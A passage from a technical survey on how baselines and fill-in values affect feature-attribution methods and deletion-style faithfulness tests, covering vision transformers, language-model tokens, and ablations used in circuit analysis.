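Deleting one patch at a time also misses redundant evidence. If a network recognises a car from either of two wheels, removing one wheel changes nothing, so an attribution that credits both wheels scores lower. The score measures agreement with one particular attribution method, which blanks one patch at a time with the same fill-in and would get a perfect 1 on the fine-tuned model. This may help explain why the best method for a standard ResNet-50 scored only 0.25, while BagNet-33, a network that adds up evidence from small pieces of the image, reached 0.797 with its own built-in explanations. When evidence adds up this way, removing one piece shows what it contributed. Hesse and colleagues accept the restriction to single patches as a necessary simplification.

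### Masking inside a transformer

A vision transformer needs no fill-in value, because the tester can drop the tokens of the removed patches before the first attention layer. The remaining tokens keep their original positions. In each attention layer, every token takes a weighted average of information from the others, so the tester can instead block attention to the removed patches in every layer. The remaining weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. If a token's weights on three patches are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first changes the other two to 0.6 and 0.4.

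The comparison of four explanations worked properly when the experimenters dropped tokens from a vision transformer. Dropping them according to the transformer's own LIME explanation changed its predictions fastest, followed by the explanation of a second transformer trained from a different start. The ResNet-50's explanation and the random one had little effect. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* also reports results from retraining both kinds of network with half the patches missing. The ResNet-50 behaved very differently afterwards, and the test could then distinguish between its explanations. The transformer hardly changed, which suggests that it could already handle missing tokens and didn't need the retraining, which takes about 20 hours on four processors for a network of this size.

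Internal masking still involves a baseline in one respect. Even with every patch removed, a typical vision transformer keeps the extra token it uses to collect information for classification, so it still returns class probabilities. Those probabilities are the output on the baseline, and a tester should check them as with any other baseline.

Blücher and colleagues found that filling removed image segments with a diffusion model had nearly the same effect on a vision transformer as omitting their tokens. As they removed more random segments, the probability of the original class fell at almost the same rate with both methods, and the transformer's internal representations of the remaining patches were similar. This partly answers the objection that inpainting keeps the output high by restoring the evidence. Omitting tokens restores nothing, so in this case the transformer must have recognised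 the object from what was left. But random removal leaves pieces of the object all over the picture. The two methods might well give different results if an explanation removed the whole object and left only the background. Diffusion also needs far more computation, so omitting the tokens is simpler for a vision transformer.

### A case from breast imaging

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared internal masking with ordinary fill-ins on a model that classifies MRI scans of single breasts as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The model is a transformer that reads each scan as a series of flat slices and then combines them. The dataset had 1,022 labelled scans, and the model classified 57% of the 116 test scans correctly.

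The deletion test used four rules for removing patches. Two replaced them with constant values ten standard deviations below and above the mean ("black" and "white"), outside the range of any test scan. The third used each scan's lowest intensity, and the fourth blocked attention to the removed patches. The table shows the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, for the two leading methods and a random ordering. Gradient Attention Rollout traces attention through the layers and weights it by the gradients for a class.

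| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Random ordering | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |

Gradient Attention Rollout did slightly better than Grad-CAM with black replacement, Grad-CAM did slightly better with lowest-intensity and white replacement, and the two tied with attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement rule. That overstates the evidence for these two methods, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap under every rule and the largest gap between them is 0.010.

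The last row shows a much larger effect. With black patches, a random ordering did almost as well as the best explanation and better than one of the six methods tested. Black patches apparently disrupted the model wherever they were. With attention masking, the gap between the random ordering and the two best methods grew from about 0.01 to 0.18.

Poolpol and colleagues chose attention masking for the rest of their experiments because it removes a patch from the computation completely, leaves the other intensities unchanged and separates the methods more clearly. The first reason is the strongest. Clear separation is useful, but a test can have it and still rank the methods wrongly. They tested one model of moderate accuracy on one data set, so the result may not hold for stronger classifiers.

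## Testing an explanation with its own baseline or with another

A deletion test is matched if its fill-in value is the same as the explanation's baseline, and mismatched if they differ.

### One explanation, two verdicts

In the earlier example of the courier's tariff $f=2x_1+x_2$, for one kilometre and three parcels, the winner depended on the fill-in. The explanation with baseline $(0,0)$ removes parcels first. With fill-in $(0,0)$, the area under its deletion curve is 2.25, against 2.75 for the reverse order, so it wins the matched test. With fill-in $(0,2)$, the areas are 3.75 and 3.25, so it loses. With a fill-in of zero kilometres and $b$ parcels, removing the parcels lowers the price by $3-b$ and removing the distance lowers it by 2, so the explanation wins only when $b$ is below 1.

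Neither test is wrong, and measuring more deletion curves can't settle whether a customer should compare the price with the price for zero parcels or for two. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers, so resolving the dispute is a modelling decision.

### When removing a feature raises the output

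A deletion test expects the output to fall, which is not always what happens. For $f=\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(5,1)$, the output is 1.

| Order of removal | Outputs, fill-in 0 | Area | Outputs, fill-in 10 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ first | 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1, 1, 10 | 3.25 |
| $x_2$ first | 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1, 5, 10 | 5.25 |

Replacing either feature with 0 makes the output 0, so every explanation gets the same score when the test fills in zeros. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros credits only $x_2$, the bottleneck, but an explanation that credited only $x_1$ would score just as highly on this matched test.

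With a fill-in of 10, removing $x_1$ changes nothing and removing $x_2$ raises the output to 5, so the explanation that found the bottleneck now gets the worse score. If the features are supplies of two parts, "removing" the scarce part means supplying ten of it, and the extra production lowers the explanation's score.

A matched explanation does better here if features are ranked by signed attribution. From a baseline of $(10,10)$, both Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients give $x_2$ the more negative attribution, so a signed ranking removes $x_1$ first and gets the better area, 3.25. A ranking by absolute size removes $x_2$ first and gets 5.25, even though removing $x_2$ changes the output more.

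### How much matching helps on real models

Blücher and colleagues measured the advantage by computing Shapley values for a ResNet50 with four replacement rules, then testing each set of attributions with all four rules. The table gives the lead of the matched Shapley values, those computed with the test's own rule, in symmetric relevance gain. This score combines both orders of removal and is 0 for a random ordering.

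| Test's fill-in | Lead over the best mismatched rule | Lead over the worst mismatched rule |
|---|---|---|
| mean colour | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| pieces of training photographs | 0.061 | 0.072 |
| colours from the same photograph | −0.0015 | 0.036 |
| simple inpainting | 0.048 | 0.070 |

They repeated the comparison with a test that only removes the most influential segments first. Across both kinds of test, the matched rule came first in six of eight comparisons and lost the other two by 0.0015 and 0.0007. The size of its advantage varied. Shapley values computed with training photographs did about as well as the matched ones in the two tests that filled segments with a single colour, but did much worse in the inpainting test.

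They then compared Shapley values with other methods, using simple inpainting as the fill-in:

| Method | Replacement rule | Symmetric relevance gain |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | simple inpainting (matched) | 0.47 |
| Shapley values | mean colour | 0.40 |
| Relevance propagation | none | 0.35 |
| PredDiff | simple inpainting (matched) | 0.33 |
| ArchAttribute | simple inpainting (matched) | 0.25 |
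| Saliency | none | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | zero baseline | 0.23 |

Shapley values that used mean colour, the worst of the mismatched rules, still beat every other method. Blücher and colleagues find this reassuring because it suggests that the choice of fill-in doesn't dominate the test.

Results for the two other matched methods support them. PredDiff removes one segment from the complete photograph, and ArchAttribute adds one segment to a photograph in which everything else is filled in. Both used the test's own fill-in but scored below Shapley values with a mismatched one. If the photographs had the usual preprocessing, the zero baseline of integrated gradients was the mean colour, the same baseline as the mismatched Shapley values, so the gap between 0.23 and 0.40 must come from something other than the baseline. One possible cause is that the Shapley values were computed for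 the same 25 segments that the test removed, while integrated gradients scored single pixels and the scores were then averaged over each segment.

However, mismatched Shapley values don't beat the alternatives for every fill-in. One test filled segments with a diffusion model, which took too much compute to use for calculating Shapley values, so no method was matched to the test's fill-in. When the most influential segments were removed first, Shapley values with training photographs gained 0.22 over a random ordering, relevance propagation gained 0.21, and Shapley values with the mean colour gained 0.20. These scores are nearly tied, and relevance propagation needs only one backward pass through the network.

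*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* offers more limited evidence about integrated gradients. Sturmfels and colleagues used several baselines to rank the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified photographs, then replaced the top pixels with either the mean colour or a blurred copy of the image. Baselines drawn from training images or uniform noise did better than most others in both tests. The blurred baseline matched them when the test used a copy blurred with the same filter width. The researchers wondered whether uniform noise would likewise do better in a test that replaces pixels with noise, and training images in a test that replaces them with pixels from other images, but they left both experiments for later.

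The effect also occurs in text. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared three methods on a classifier that labels sentences as positive or negative. Leave-one-out deletes a word and records the change in output. Marg averages the output over words that a language model considers likely in that position. HEDGE scores a group of words by replacing all the others with a padding token. The table gives the area under the curve for three tests, each of which changes the text the way one of these methods does.

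| Method | Delete the top words (lower is better) | Replace the top words with likely ones (lower is better) | Pad the least important words (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.526** | 0.666 | 0.896 |
| Marg | 0.588 | **0.617** | 0.874 |
| HEDGE | 0.638 | 0.702 | **0.984** |

Each method beats the others on the test that most resembles it. HEDGE came last on the other two tests, and its win is harder to interpret because the test it won also removes the least important words first, so two settings changed at once.

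### Fair or circular

The argument for testing an explanation with its own baseline is that an attribution is relative to that baseline. An explanation with a mean-colour baseline is meant to identify the pixels that raised the score relative to mean-coloured ones. Blacking those pixels out tests a different comparison, so a poor score could simply mean that black and the mean colour have different effects. Matching the baselines is also the only way to compare two methods fairly, because a method that shares the test's baseline has an advantage over one that does not, regardless of how well either explains the model.

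The argument against testing an explanation with its own baseline is that the test can repeat the method's own calculation. Ju and colleagues point out that a deletion test is a way of attributing importance to features, and that deleting a single word is exactly leave-one-out. They conclude that such a test measures how similar two attribution methods are, not whether either is faithful, and that nobody should use it to compare methods.

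That conclusion goes too far, because the circularity is complete only for the removal of one feature. Suppose that a classifier's score for "car" is 1 if either of two wheels is visible, plus 0.4 if a number plate is visible, and that absent parts are blank. Blanking one part at a time gives each wheel an attribution of 0, since the other wheel is still there, and gives the plate 0.4. Baseline Shapley with the same blank baseline gives each wheel 0.5 and the plate 0.4. Both methods match a test that fills with blanks:

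| Method | Order of removal | Scores | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| one part at a time | plate, wheel, wheel | 1.4, 1, 1, 0 | 0.90 |
| Baseline Shapley | wheel, wheel, plate | 1.4, 1.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.83 |

The test correctly favours Baseline Shapley, because its later steps measure joint effects that the other method never computed. This may also explain why PredDiff, which removes one segment at a time, did worse than Shapley values when both used the test's baseline. Hama and colleagues showed that even Shapley values can lose a matched test when features overlap.

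A matched test can therefore compare methods that share a baseline and catch a method that ignores it. In the courier example, the plain gradient ranks distance first, because 2 is larger than 1. With fill-in $(0,0)$, this ranking gets the worse of the two possible areas, 2.75, which shows that the gradient doesn't explain why the delivery costs more than nothing. With fill-in $(0,2)$, the same ranking gets the best possible area, but only by luck, because the gradient doesn't use that baseline or any other.

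Testing an explanation with its own baseline can't show that the baseline is a good one. For a linear model, any baseline gives an optimal order of features when the test uses the same baseline, even an absurd one such as a delivery of minus forty parcels.

The area also can't check the sizes of attributions, because it depends only on their order. Picard and colleagues derive the attributions that several methods give for a linear model. RISE, which averages the output over random masks, gives each feature half its own contribution plus the same constant. For the courier, that is 3.5 for distance and 4 for parcels. A third feature that doesn't affect the price, such as the colour of the van, would get 2.5. The order is still right, so RISE gets the best possible score in a test with a fill-in of zero, though its attributions sum to 10 for a price of 5. Picard and colleagues' printed formula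 for integrated gradients gives half the correct value, because they differentiate with respect to the input instead of the point on the path. That mistake wouldn't change the deletion score either.

### Tests with a known answer

One way to avoid this problem is to build a model whose workings are known, so that nobody has to infer the right attributions from a deletion curve. Training a network on artificial data is not enough, because the network may learn something other than what its designers intended. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another at the edge. The network classified both correctly but used only the objects at the edge.

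They therefore set a network's weights by hand. Each image has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background of (20, 20, 20). The network counts the pixels of each patch colour and outputs the most common one. Pixels of the winning colour should get an attribution of 1, pixels of the other patch colours −1, and the background 0. To imitate how trained networks behave on unfamiliar inputs, Zhang and colleagues added channels that respond to any other colour and disturb the count in arbitrary ways. Black activates these channels, although people can hardly tell it from the background.

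Each method's score, between 0 and 1, combined how much of its attribution fell on the relevant pixels with how many of those pixels it covered. A method needed at least 0.5 to pass. Integrated gradients and occlusion both passed with the true background as the baseline and failed with a black baseline.

With the true background as the baseline, background pixels equal their baseline value, so integrated gradients gives them no credit. With a black baseline, they differ from it by 20 in each channel, and the path starts at a colour that disturbs the network. Passing the test with the true background is therefore less impressive, because a map that marked every pixel unlike the background would also find all the relevant pixels without using the network. Such a map couldn't tell which pixels count for the winning colour and which against it, though. Zhang and colleagues say that their test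 can only expose unfaithful methods and that passing it proves little.

They also checked whether insertion and deletion tests, both with a black fill-in, would rank eight methods as the known answer did. The tests mostly did not, with a rank correlation of 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion. Integrated gradients came first in both tests but seventh against the known answer. IBA, which restricts how much information passes through one of the network's layers, came second against the known answer but seventh on insertion and last on deletion.

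The result for integrated gradients looks like an effect of matching baselines, since a black baseline would have represented absence the same way the tests did. The paper is inconsistent about which baseline the ordinary version used. The main text says black, while a list of settings in the appendix gives the true background. Black fits the method's seventh place better, because the true background improved its score a great deal.

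If the baseline was black, the explanation was not simply wrong, because replacing the grey background with black does change this network's output. Background pixels therefore deserve some credit in a comparison with black. They get none in the known answer because its designers defined a pixel's relevance as the effect of adding it to the grey background. The known answer thus has its own baseline, and black counts as incorrect in this experiment only because somebody decided beforehand what absence means, which nobody does for a network trained on photographs.

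Zhang and colleagues blame the unfamiliar colours for the poor agreement. In a variant they describe as free of this effect, the correlations rose to 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion. But they compared that variant with a different version of the known answer, which also includes the pixels that count against the winning colour, and they write in their appendix that the network could still react to unfamiliar colours. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about the cause.

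In a simpler setup, images have white pixels on a black background, and the network counts the white pixels and returns the remainder after division by 30. Black is the true background, the default baseline and the color that replaces removed pixels. The rankings of eleven explanation methods from insertion and deletion tests agreed closely with the known answer, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt the tests because removing 30 white pixels leaves the remainder unchanged. They removed one pixel at a time and counted a step as correct if the output changed. Replacing a black pixel with black never changes the output, so in this setup the tests could hardly fail to identify which pixels mattered.

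## Language models: tokens and internal activations

In the artificial images used for counting white pixels, black stood for absence because the designers had made it the background, but text has no background. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each one into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. The zero vector can serve as a baseline in the calculations, but it usually isn't the embedding of any word. In some models it is the embedding of the pad token, which fills out short inputs. Enguehard (2023) warns in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* that the zero vector could still lie close to the embedding of a word with a specific meaning.

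### Ways to make a token absent

| Method | Positions of the other tokens | What is left in the gap | Does the model know it from training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete the token | later tokens move up | nothing, so the sentence may be ungrammatical or say something else | yes for each token, not always for the sequence |
| mask token | unchanged | a marked gap | yes, if the model learned by filling in gaps |
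| pad token | unchanged | a token that normally carries no content | rarely as part of a sentence |
| zero embedding | unchanged | a vector that matches no word | no |
| average embedding | unchanged | a blend of all words | no |
| blocked attention | unchanged | a token that the others can't read | rarely in the middle of a text |

Deleting a token can change what a sentence claims, even though deletion looks like the most natural option. For example, deleting "not" from "the film is not good" leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning.

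The mask token in BERT and similar models is the closest thing to an input that a model has learned to treat as missing. Autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, have no mask token, so *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes zero embeddings and pad tokens as out-of-distribution inputs for them. The paper's model is a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked positions, so the mask token is an in-distribution baseline for it.

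In a chat model, some tokens only mark where the user's turn begins and ends. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) keeps these tokens in the baseline but replaces the user's words with pad tokens and the picture with a black image. The attributions then explain the effect of the message rather than the effect of the conversation format.

### Shapley values over tokens

*TabSHAP* (2026) explains language models that classify table rows written out as text. It treats each field as one feature and removes the field's whole string, because masking single tokens could turn "Age: 50" into "Age: 0", which states a false age instead of leaving it out. A coalition's value is the similarity between the model's class probabilities on the shortened prompt and on the full one.

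To save model calls, TabSHAP runs every prompt that lacks one field, plus a random sample of other combinations. A field's score is the average value of the prompts that contain it minus the average value of those that don't. This score approximates the Shapley value, and the approximation can be poor when the random sample is small. Suppose three fields independently contribute 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the value, which are then their Shapley values. If the method ran only the three prompts that lack one field, the scores would be 0.25, −0.05 and −0.2. The order is right, but the scores sum to zero instead of 1, and two helpful fields get negative scores.

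Language models usually sample their output from a probability distribution, so a coalition's value can change from run to run. *llmSHAP* (2025) averages several outputs for each coalition and warns that some of the Shapley axioms can still fail. For example, a token with no effect may get credit because the runs with and without it differ by chance. Using the probability of one fixed answer as the value avoids this randomness.

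Exact Shapley values take too much computation for long inputs. *CausalPrune* (2026), a method for discarding tokens in models that process images and text, defines an absent token as a zero vector and computes a score with one forward and one backward pass. The score approximates the Shapley value if tokens interact only weakly, but words often interact strongly. Suppose "not" alone changes a sentiment score by −0.2 and "bad" alone by −0.8, while "not bad" changes it by +0.4. The Shapley value of "bad" is −0.1. The Shapley value of "not" is 0.5, the average of its effect when added before "bad" (−0.2) and after it (+1.2).

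### Integrated gradients between embeddings

For text, integrated gradients moves each token's embedding in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value, then sums the attributions over the embedding's dimensions. If the baseline is a pad token, the points between it and "good" are not embeddings of any word, so the model has never processed them. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measured the average distance from such points to the nearest word in the vocabulary.

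Their alternative, discretised integrated gradients, follows a path that stays closer to real words. Starting from the word being explained, it picks a nearby vocabulary word, adjusts any coordinate that doesn't lie between the word and the baseline, and repeats the step from the word it picked. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, this reduced the average distance from the path to real words from 0.344 to 0.229 on SST2, a data set of sentences from film reviews. With a pad baseline, the method beat ordinary integrated gradients and three other methods in eight of nine combinations of model and data set.

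Enguehard instead objects that moving all the words at once produces intermediate sentences with a different meaning. Sequential integrated gradients moves one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. Enguehard also replaced the pad baseline with the mask token. The table shows SST2 results for comprehensiveness, the drop in the predicted class's probability after removing the top 20% of words. Higher scores are better.

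| Method | DistilBERT, pad | DistilBERT, mask | BERT, pad | BERT, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.235 | 0.345 |
| Discretised integrated gradients | 0.310 | 0.384 | 0.292 | 0.287 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

With the mask token, ordinary integrated gradients scored better than the discretised version, so the lead that Sanyal and Ren found for the latter seems to depend on the pad baseline. Gradient times input, in the first row, uses neither token, and its scores stayed the same, which suggests that the test itself didn't change. A second test in the same experiments, based on log probability, is harder to trust. Its score for gradient times input on BERT moved from −0.454 to −0.263, so the test's fill-in probably changed along with the baseline.

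The sequential method hardly depends on the choice of token, but its integral turns out to be unnecessary. Only one word moves along each path, so by completeness the attributions of that word's dimensions add up to

$$F(x)-F(x\text{ with word }i\text{ masked})$$

where $F$ is the model's output. Two model runs give this difference exactly. Apart from a final rescaling, sequential integrated gradients is therefore leave-one-out with a mask token, and it shares that method's weakness with redundant evidence. A sentence in SST2 has about 25 words, so leave-one-out needs 26 model runs, while the sequential method with 10 steps needs about 250 gradient calculations.

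Newer models raise the same problem. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that integrated gradients with a zero-embedding baseline performs poorly for large language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes every point on the path from the mask token to a real token as one its model saw in training, but the model saw only the two endpoints, not the blends between them, such as 40% "good" and 60% mask.

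Another diffusion study, *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026), interpolates linearly between two sets of activations at a chosen layer instead of changing the input embeddings. One set comes from running the model with the real prompt and the other from running it with the prompt masked, with the text generated so far held fixed in both runs. The attributions then add up to the effect of inserting the prompt.

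### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Deletion tests on text often go by the names comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which Sanyal and Ren take from DeYoung and colleagues. If $p$ is the probability of the predicted class,

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\text{ without the top }k\%\text{ of words})$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(\text{only the top }k\%\text{ of words})$$

Suppose a model is 95% confident that a review is positive. If its confidence drops to 40% when the words an explanation ranks highest are removed, comprehensiveness is 0.55. If its confidence is 90% when it is given only those words, sufficiency is 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency count in the explanation's favour. Comprehensiveness corresponds to a single point on a deletion curve, and sufficiency to a single point on an insertion curve, rather than to the area under either curve.

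Both tests produce unusual texts, especially sufficiency, which leaves five words of a 25-word sentence. Zhao and Shan proposed softer versions that keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and set the embeddings of the other words to zero. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities on the original and altered texts, and $\Delta_0$ the distance when every embedding is zero. Their scores are

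$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\;\Delta_0-\Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

$\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ comes from texts that tend to keep the important words, and $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ from texts that tend to lose them. Higher values are better for both.

### Controlling how much text remains

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, by Huang and Chan, shows that this procedure is unfair to methods that give words low scores. A method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text, so the output stays closer to the original even if the method ranks the words poorly. On IMDb film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, compared with 18 for integrated gradients. Random scores got a Soft-NS of 0.132, better than integrated gradients (0.089) and every other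 method except the paper's own, Grad-ELLM.

The correction raises all of a method's scores $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

For example, suppose one explanation scores four words 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them the squares of those scores, 0.81, 0.25, 0.01 and 0.01. Both rank the words the same way, but the test keeps 1.6 words on average with the first explanation and 1.08 with the second. With $\pi=0.4$, the correction leaves the first scores unchanged and takes the square root of the second, so both explanations get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

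They compared nine methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using three classification data sets and two of open-ended writing. Grad-ELLM, which combines attention with gradients, had the best average on the corrected Soft-NC for both models. It scored 0.919 on one and 0.520 on the other, compared with 0.779 and 0.499 for random scores. No method was consistently best on the corrected Soft-NS, and most methods beat random scores only when more than half the text remained.

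Grad-ELLM's average of 0.919 depends heavily on the baseline in the denominator. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, it scored 2.398 because removing some of the words changed the output more than zeroing all of them did. Without BoolQ, its average on that model is 0.550, which puts it fourth, behind value zeroing (0.568), attention (0.567) and DeepLIFT (0.552). The correction equalises the amount of text, but a zero embedding still represents a missing word, and the effect of zeroing every word still sets the scale of the score.

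Removing a word can also affect the output by changing the model's attention weights. Huang and Chan therefore ran a second version that reuses the attention weights from the original text, so that only the content of the removed words is lost. In this version, Grad-ELLM came first on only one of the two models.

### Blocking attention instead

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids replacement values by leaving every token in place and changing the attention mask so that no position can attend to the removed tokens. The test removes 1%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the context tokens, once with the most influential first and once with the least influential first, and compares the generated answer with the original. The score is the symmetric relevance gain.

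On 350 questions about short passages, with Llama 3.1-8B, the scores based on overlap between the answers were:

| Method | Symmetric relevance gain |
|---|---|
| AttnLRP (relevance propagation for transformers) | 0.323 |
| MACS (their own method) | 0.315 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.055 |
| Random ordering | −0.006 |

The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.02, so the top two are tied. AtMan measures a token's importance by suppressing attention to it, which is the closest match to how the test removes tokens, yet it did worst of the four real methods. Stopping at 20% keeps the altered texts fairly close to normal ones, but it does not test how the explanations rank the remaining tokens.

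### Activations as features

Researchers also ask which parts inside a language model produce its behaviour. They treat the output of a component, such as an attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens), as a feature, and they ablate it, which means replacing that output and measuring the damage. The replacement value is a baseline in the same sense as before. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for an activation. The common alternatives are:

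| Ablation | Replacement |
|---|---|
| zero | a vector of zeros |
| mean | the component's average output over a set of inputs |
| resample | its output on another input, drawn at random |
| counterfactual | its output on a matched prompt with the key detail changed |
| optimal | the constant that does the least damage to the model's output |

Zero ablation removes a component's entire output, including the part that is the same on every input. Mean ablation keeps that constant part and removes only the variation. Resampling replaces the output with the component's output on another input, much as marginal replacement fills in missing features from a background sample.

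Suppose a component outputs 1 or 3, equally often, and the model returns its square, so the correct outputs are 1 and 9. Under zero ablation the model always returns 0, for a mean squared error of 41. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with 2, so the model returns 4 and the error is 17. Under resampling the model's output is correct half the time and off by 8 otherwise, for an error of 32. The constant that minimizes the error is $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, with which the model returns 5 and the error is 16.

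Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, prove that the optimal constant gives the smallest loss among replacements that don't depend on the input. A random replacement has the average loss of the constants it draws, and none of those can have a lower loss than the optimal one. They distinguish two kinds of damage: deletion, which removes information about the input, and spoofing, which inserts false information and makes the model treat the input as a different one or as something unlike its training data. If another replacement that doesn't depend on the input gives a higher loss than the optimal constant, the excess must come from spoofing, because the constant carries no information about the input either.

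Optimal ablation was tested on GPT-2 small with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Optimal ablation also ranked components most similarly to counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

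Optimal ablation has drawbacks too. It requires finding a constant for every component by gradient descent, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, allows up to 1,000 training steps for each. The constant also depends on the task. If every correct answer is a name, a constant that pushes the model towards names can hide the importance of a component that normally does so.

### How ablation changes conclusions about circuits

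A circuit is a small subset of a model's components that is thought to perform a task. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. For the sentences with two names, the score is the share of the model's preference for the correct name that remains after ablation. The paper that proposed the circuit for this task reported 87% under mean ablation.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with other settings. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating connections instead of whole components raised the median well above 100%. They think other settings might have led the original researchers to a different circuit.

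Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer whose workings were known because a program had compiled it. The model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection in it supplies only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with identical information. Three algorithms for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this model because they used resampling, or an approximation to it, while the reference circuit was defined by zero ablation. When the reference circuit was defined by resampling too, all three were perfect. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation is part of the definition of the task. When the task is to output a name, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants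 the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation suits one who takes that decision for granted.

Conclusions about larger models can also depend on this choice. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits worked better on the band of inputs they were extracted from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling but in none under mean ablation. Under zero ablation it disappeared, and in two models it reversed. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) builds circuits by resampling from altered prompts. Two of its circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 under mean ablation, while one in another model scored 0.92.

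Researchers can also be tempted to choose the ablation that gives the clearest result. In a pilot for *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), mean ablation hardly distinguished between groups of attention heads, and the study used zero ablation instead. It sensibly treats a large drop as evidence only that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely. More caution may be necessary because, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains, interventions often push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless, but it can also activate normally dormant parts of the network and seem to confirm a mechanism that the model doesn't use.

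### SHAP on sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary, many of which have a recognisable meaning. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used one with 32,768 features on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They trained two probes (small classifiers), one linear and one with a hidden layer, to predict from these features whether a film review is positive. They then attributed the probes' outputs to the features.

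SHAP used 100 training sentences as its background sample. Integrated gradients and the third method, which multiplies the gradient at the input by the input's difference from the baseline, both used the average of those sentences as their single baseline. Xie and Al-Moubayed avoided a zero baseline because about 87% of feature values are zero. For the linear probe, all three methods give feature $j$ the attribution $w_j(x_j-\mu_j)$, where $\mu_j$ is its average over the 100 sentences, so their perfect agreement only confirms that the code is correct. For the other probe, which isn't linear, the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SHAP was 0.62. Some of that disagreement may come from integrated gradients using the average of the 100 sentences while SHAP uses the individual sentences.

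To test the attributions, they added a fixed amount, scaled to the feature's usual activation, to one feature at the last token, then converted the features back into an activation. They measured how much this changed GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word, relative to a run that converted the unchanged features back. The table gives rank correlations over 116 features. The importance correlation compares only the sizes of the attributions and effects, and the direction correlation also includes their signs.

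| Probe | Method | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient times difference | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| linear | the probe's weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| hidden layer | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| hidden layer | integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| hidden layer | gradient times difference | 0.197 | −0.031 |

Only the three importance values above 0.25 and the direction of the probe's weights were significant after correction for the number of tests. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods is not evidence that the methods identify causes.

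That conclusion is reasonable, but the near-zero directions probably come from the averaging. They scored each feature by its mean attribution over 2,000 test sentences. For the linear probe, this is the feature's weight times the difference between its average in the test sentences and its average in the background sample. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is sampling error and its sign is nearly random. Exact Shapley values have this problem with any model, because swapping the input and the baseline reverses the sign of every attribution. The probe's weights keep their signs, which would explain their 0.410.

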